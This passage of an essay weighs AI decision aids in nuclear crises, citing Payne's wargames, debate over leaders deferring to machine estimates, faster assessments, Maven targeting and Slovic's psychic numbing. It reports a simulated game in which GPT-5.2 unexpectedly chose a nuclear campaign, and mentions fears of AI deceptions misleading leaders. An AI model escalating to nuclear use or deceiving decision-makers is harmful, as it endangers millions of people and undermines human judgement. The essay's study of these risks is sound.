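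That conclusion is fair if the condition holds, but nobody can currently show that it does. There have been no nuclear exchanges with China, so there is no record to show whether events rated at 10% happen about a tenth of the time. In Payne's games, the models usually predicted their opponents fairly well but failed at some of the most important moments. In the final turn of one game, Gemini expected GPT-5.2, which had a record of restraint, to make an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. A program that learns from an adversary's past behaviour may be least reliable when that adversary is about to do something new.

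AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that much of the worry is misplaced, because political leaders would neither hand over the most important decision of their lives nor blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. This is convincing for an explicit recommendation to launch, but less so for a machine's estimate of whether an attack is under way, because a leader may have no independent judgement of whether missiles are in the air. In the aircraft experiments, people had their own view of the picture and still often deferred to the machine.

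The Federation of American Scientists and Scharre expect AI to give leaders more time. Peters reports that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. AI cannot shorten the wait for radar confirmation, but if software cut the three-minute assessment to 30 seconds, the president would have two and a half more minutes.

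Armies do not always use the time they save to deliberate. Kahn and colleagues report that in the 2026 war against Iran, the Maven targeting system gave senior American commanders in minutes information that had once taken hours or days. This helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. In a nuclear alarm, however, the time of impact sets the deadline, so a faster assessment could allow more deliberation if procedures reserve the extra minutes for it.

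People also make mistakes in these decisions. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach accepts that decision aids could in theory correct human biases, but warns that they might also push people towards aggression. An aid that listed innocent explanations for an alarm, and the evidence that would distinguish them from an attack, would probably be safer than one that recommended a response. It could have shown Petrov's superiors that an attack with only five missiles was unlikely and that radar had not confirmed the launch.

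The psychologist Paul Slovic is more pessimistic about both people and machines. He studies psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. A leader affected by it might approve a strike that kills millions while feeling far less than those deaths warrant, so human control alone would not guarantee restraint. Slovic (2026), in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, fears that AI's deceptions and those of our own minds may make nuclear war inevitable unless states eliminate the weapons. He recommends making their use less likely in the meantime.
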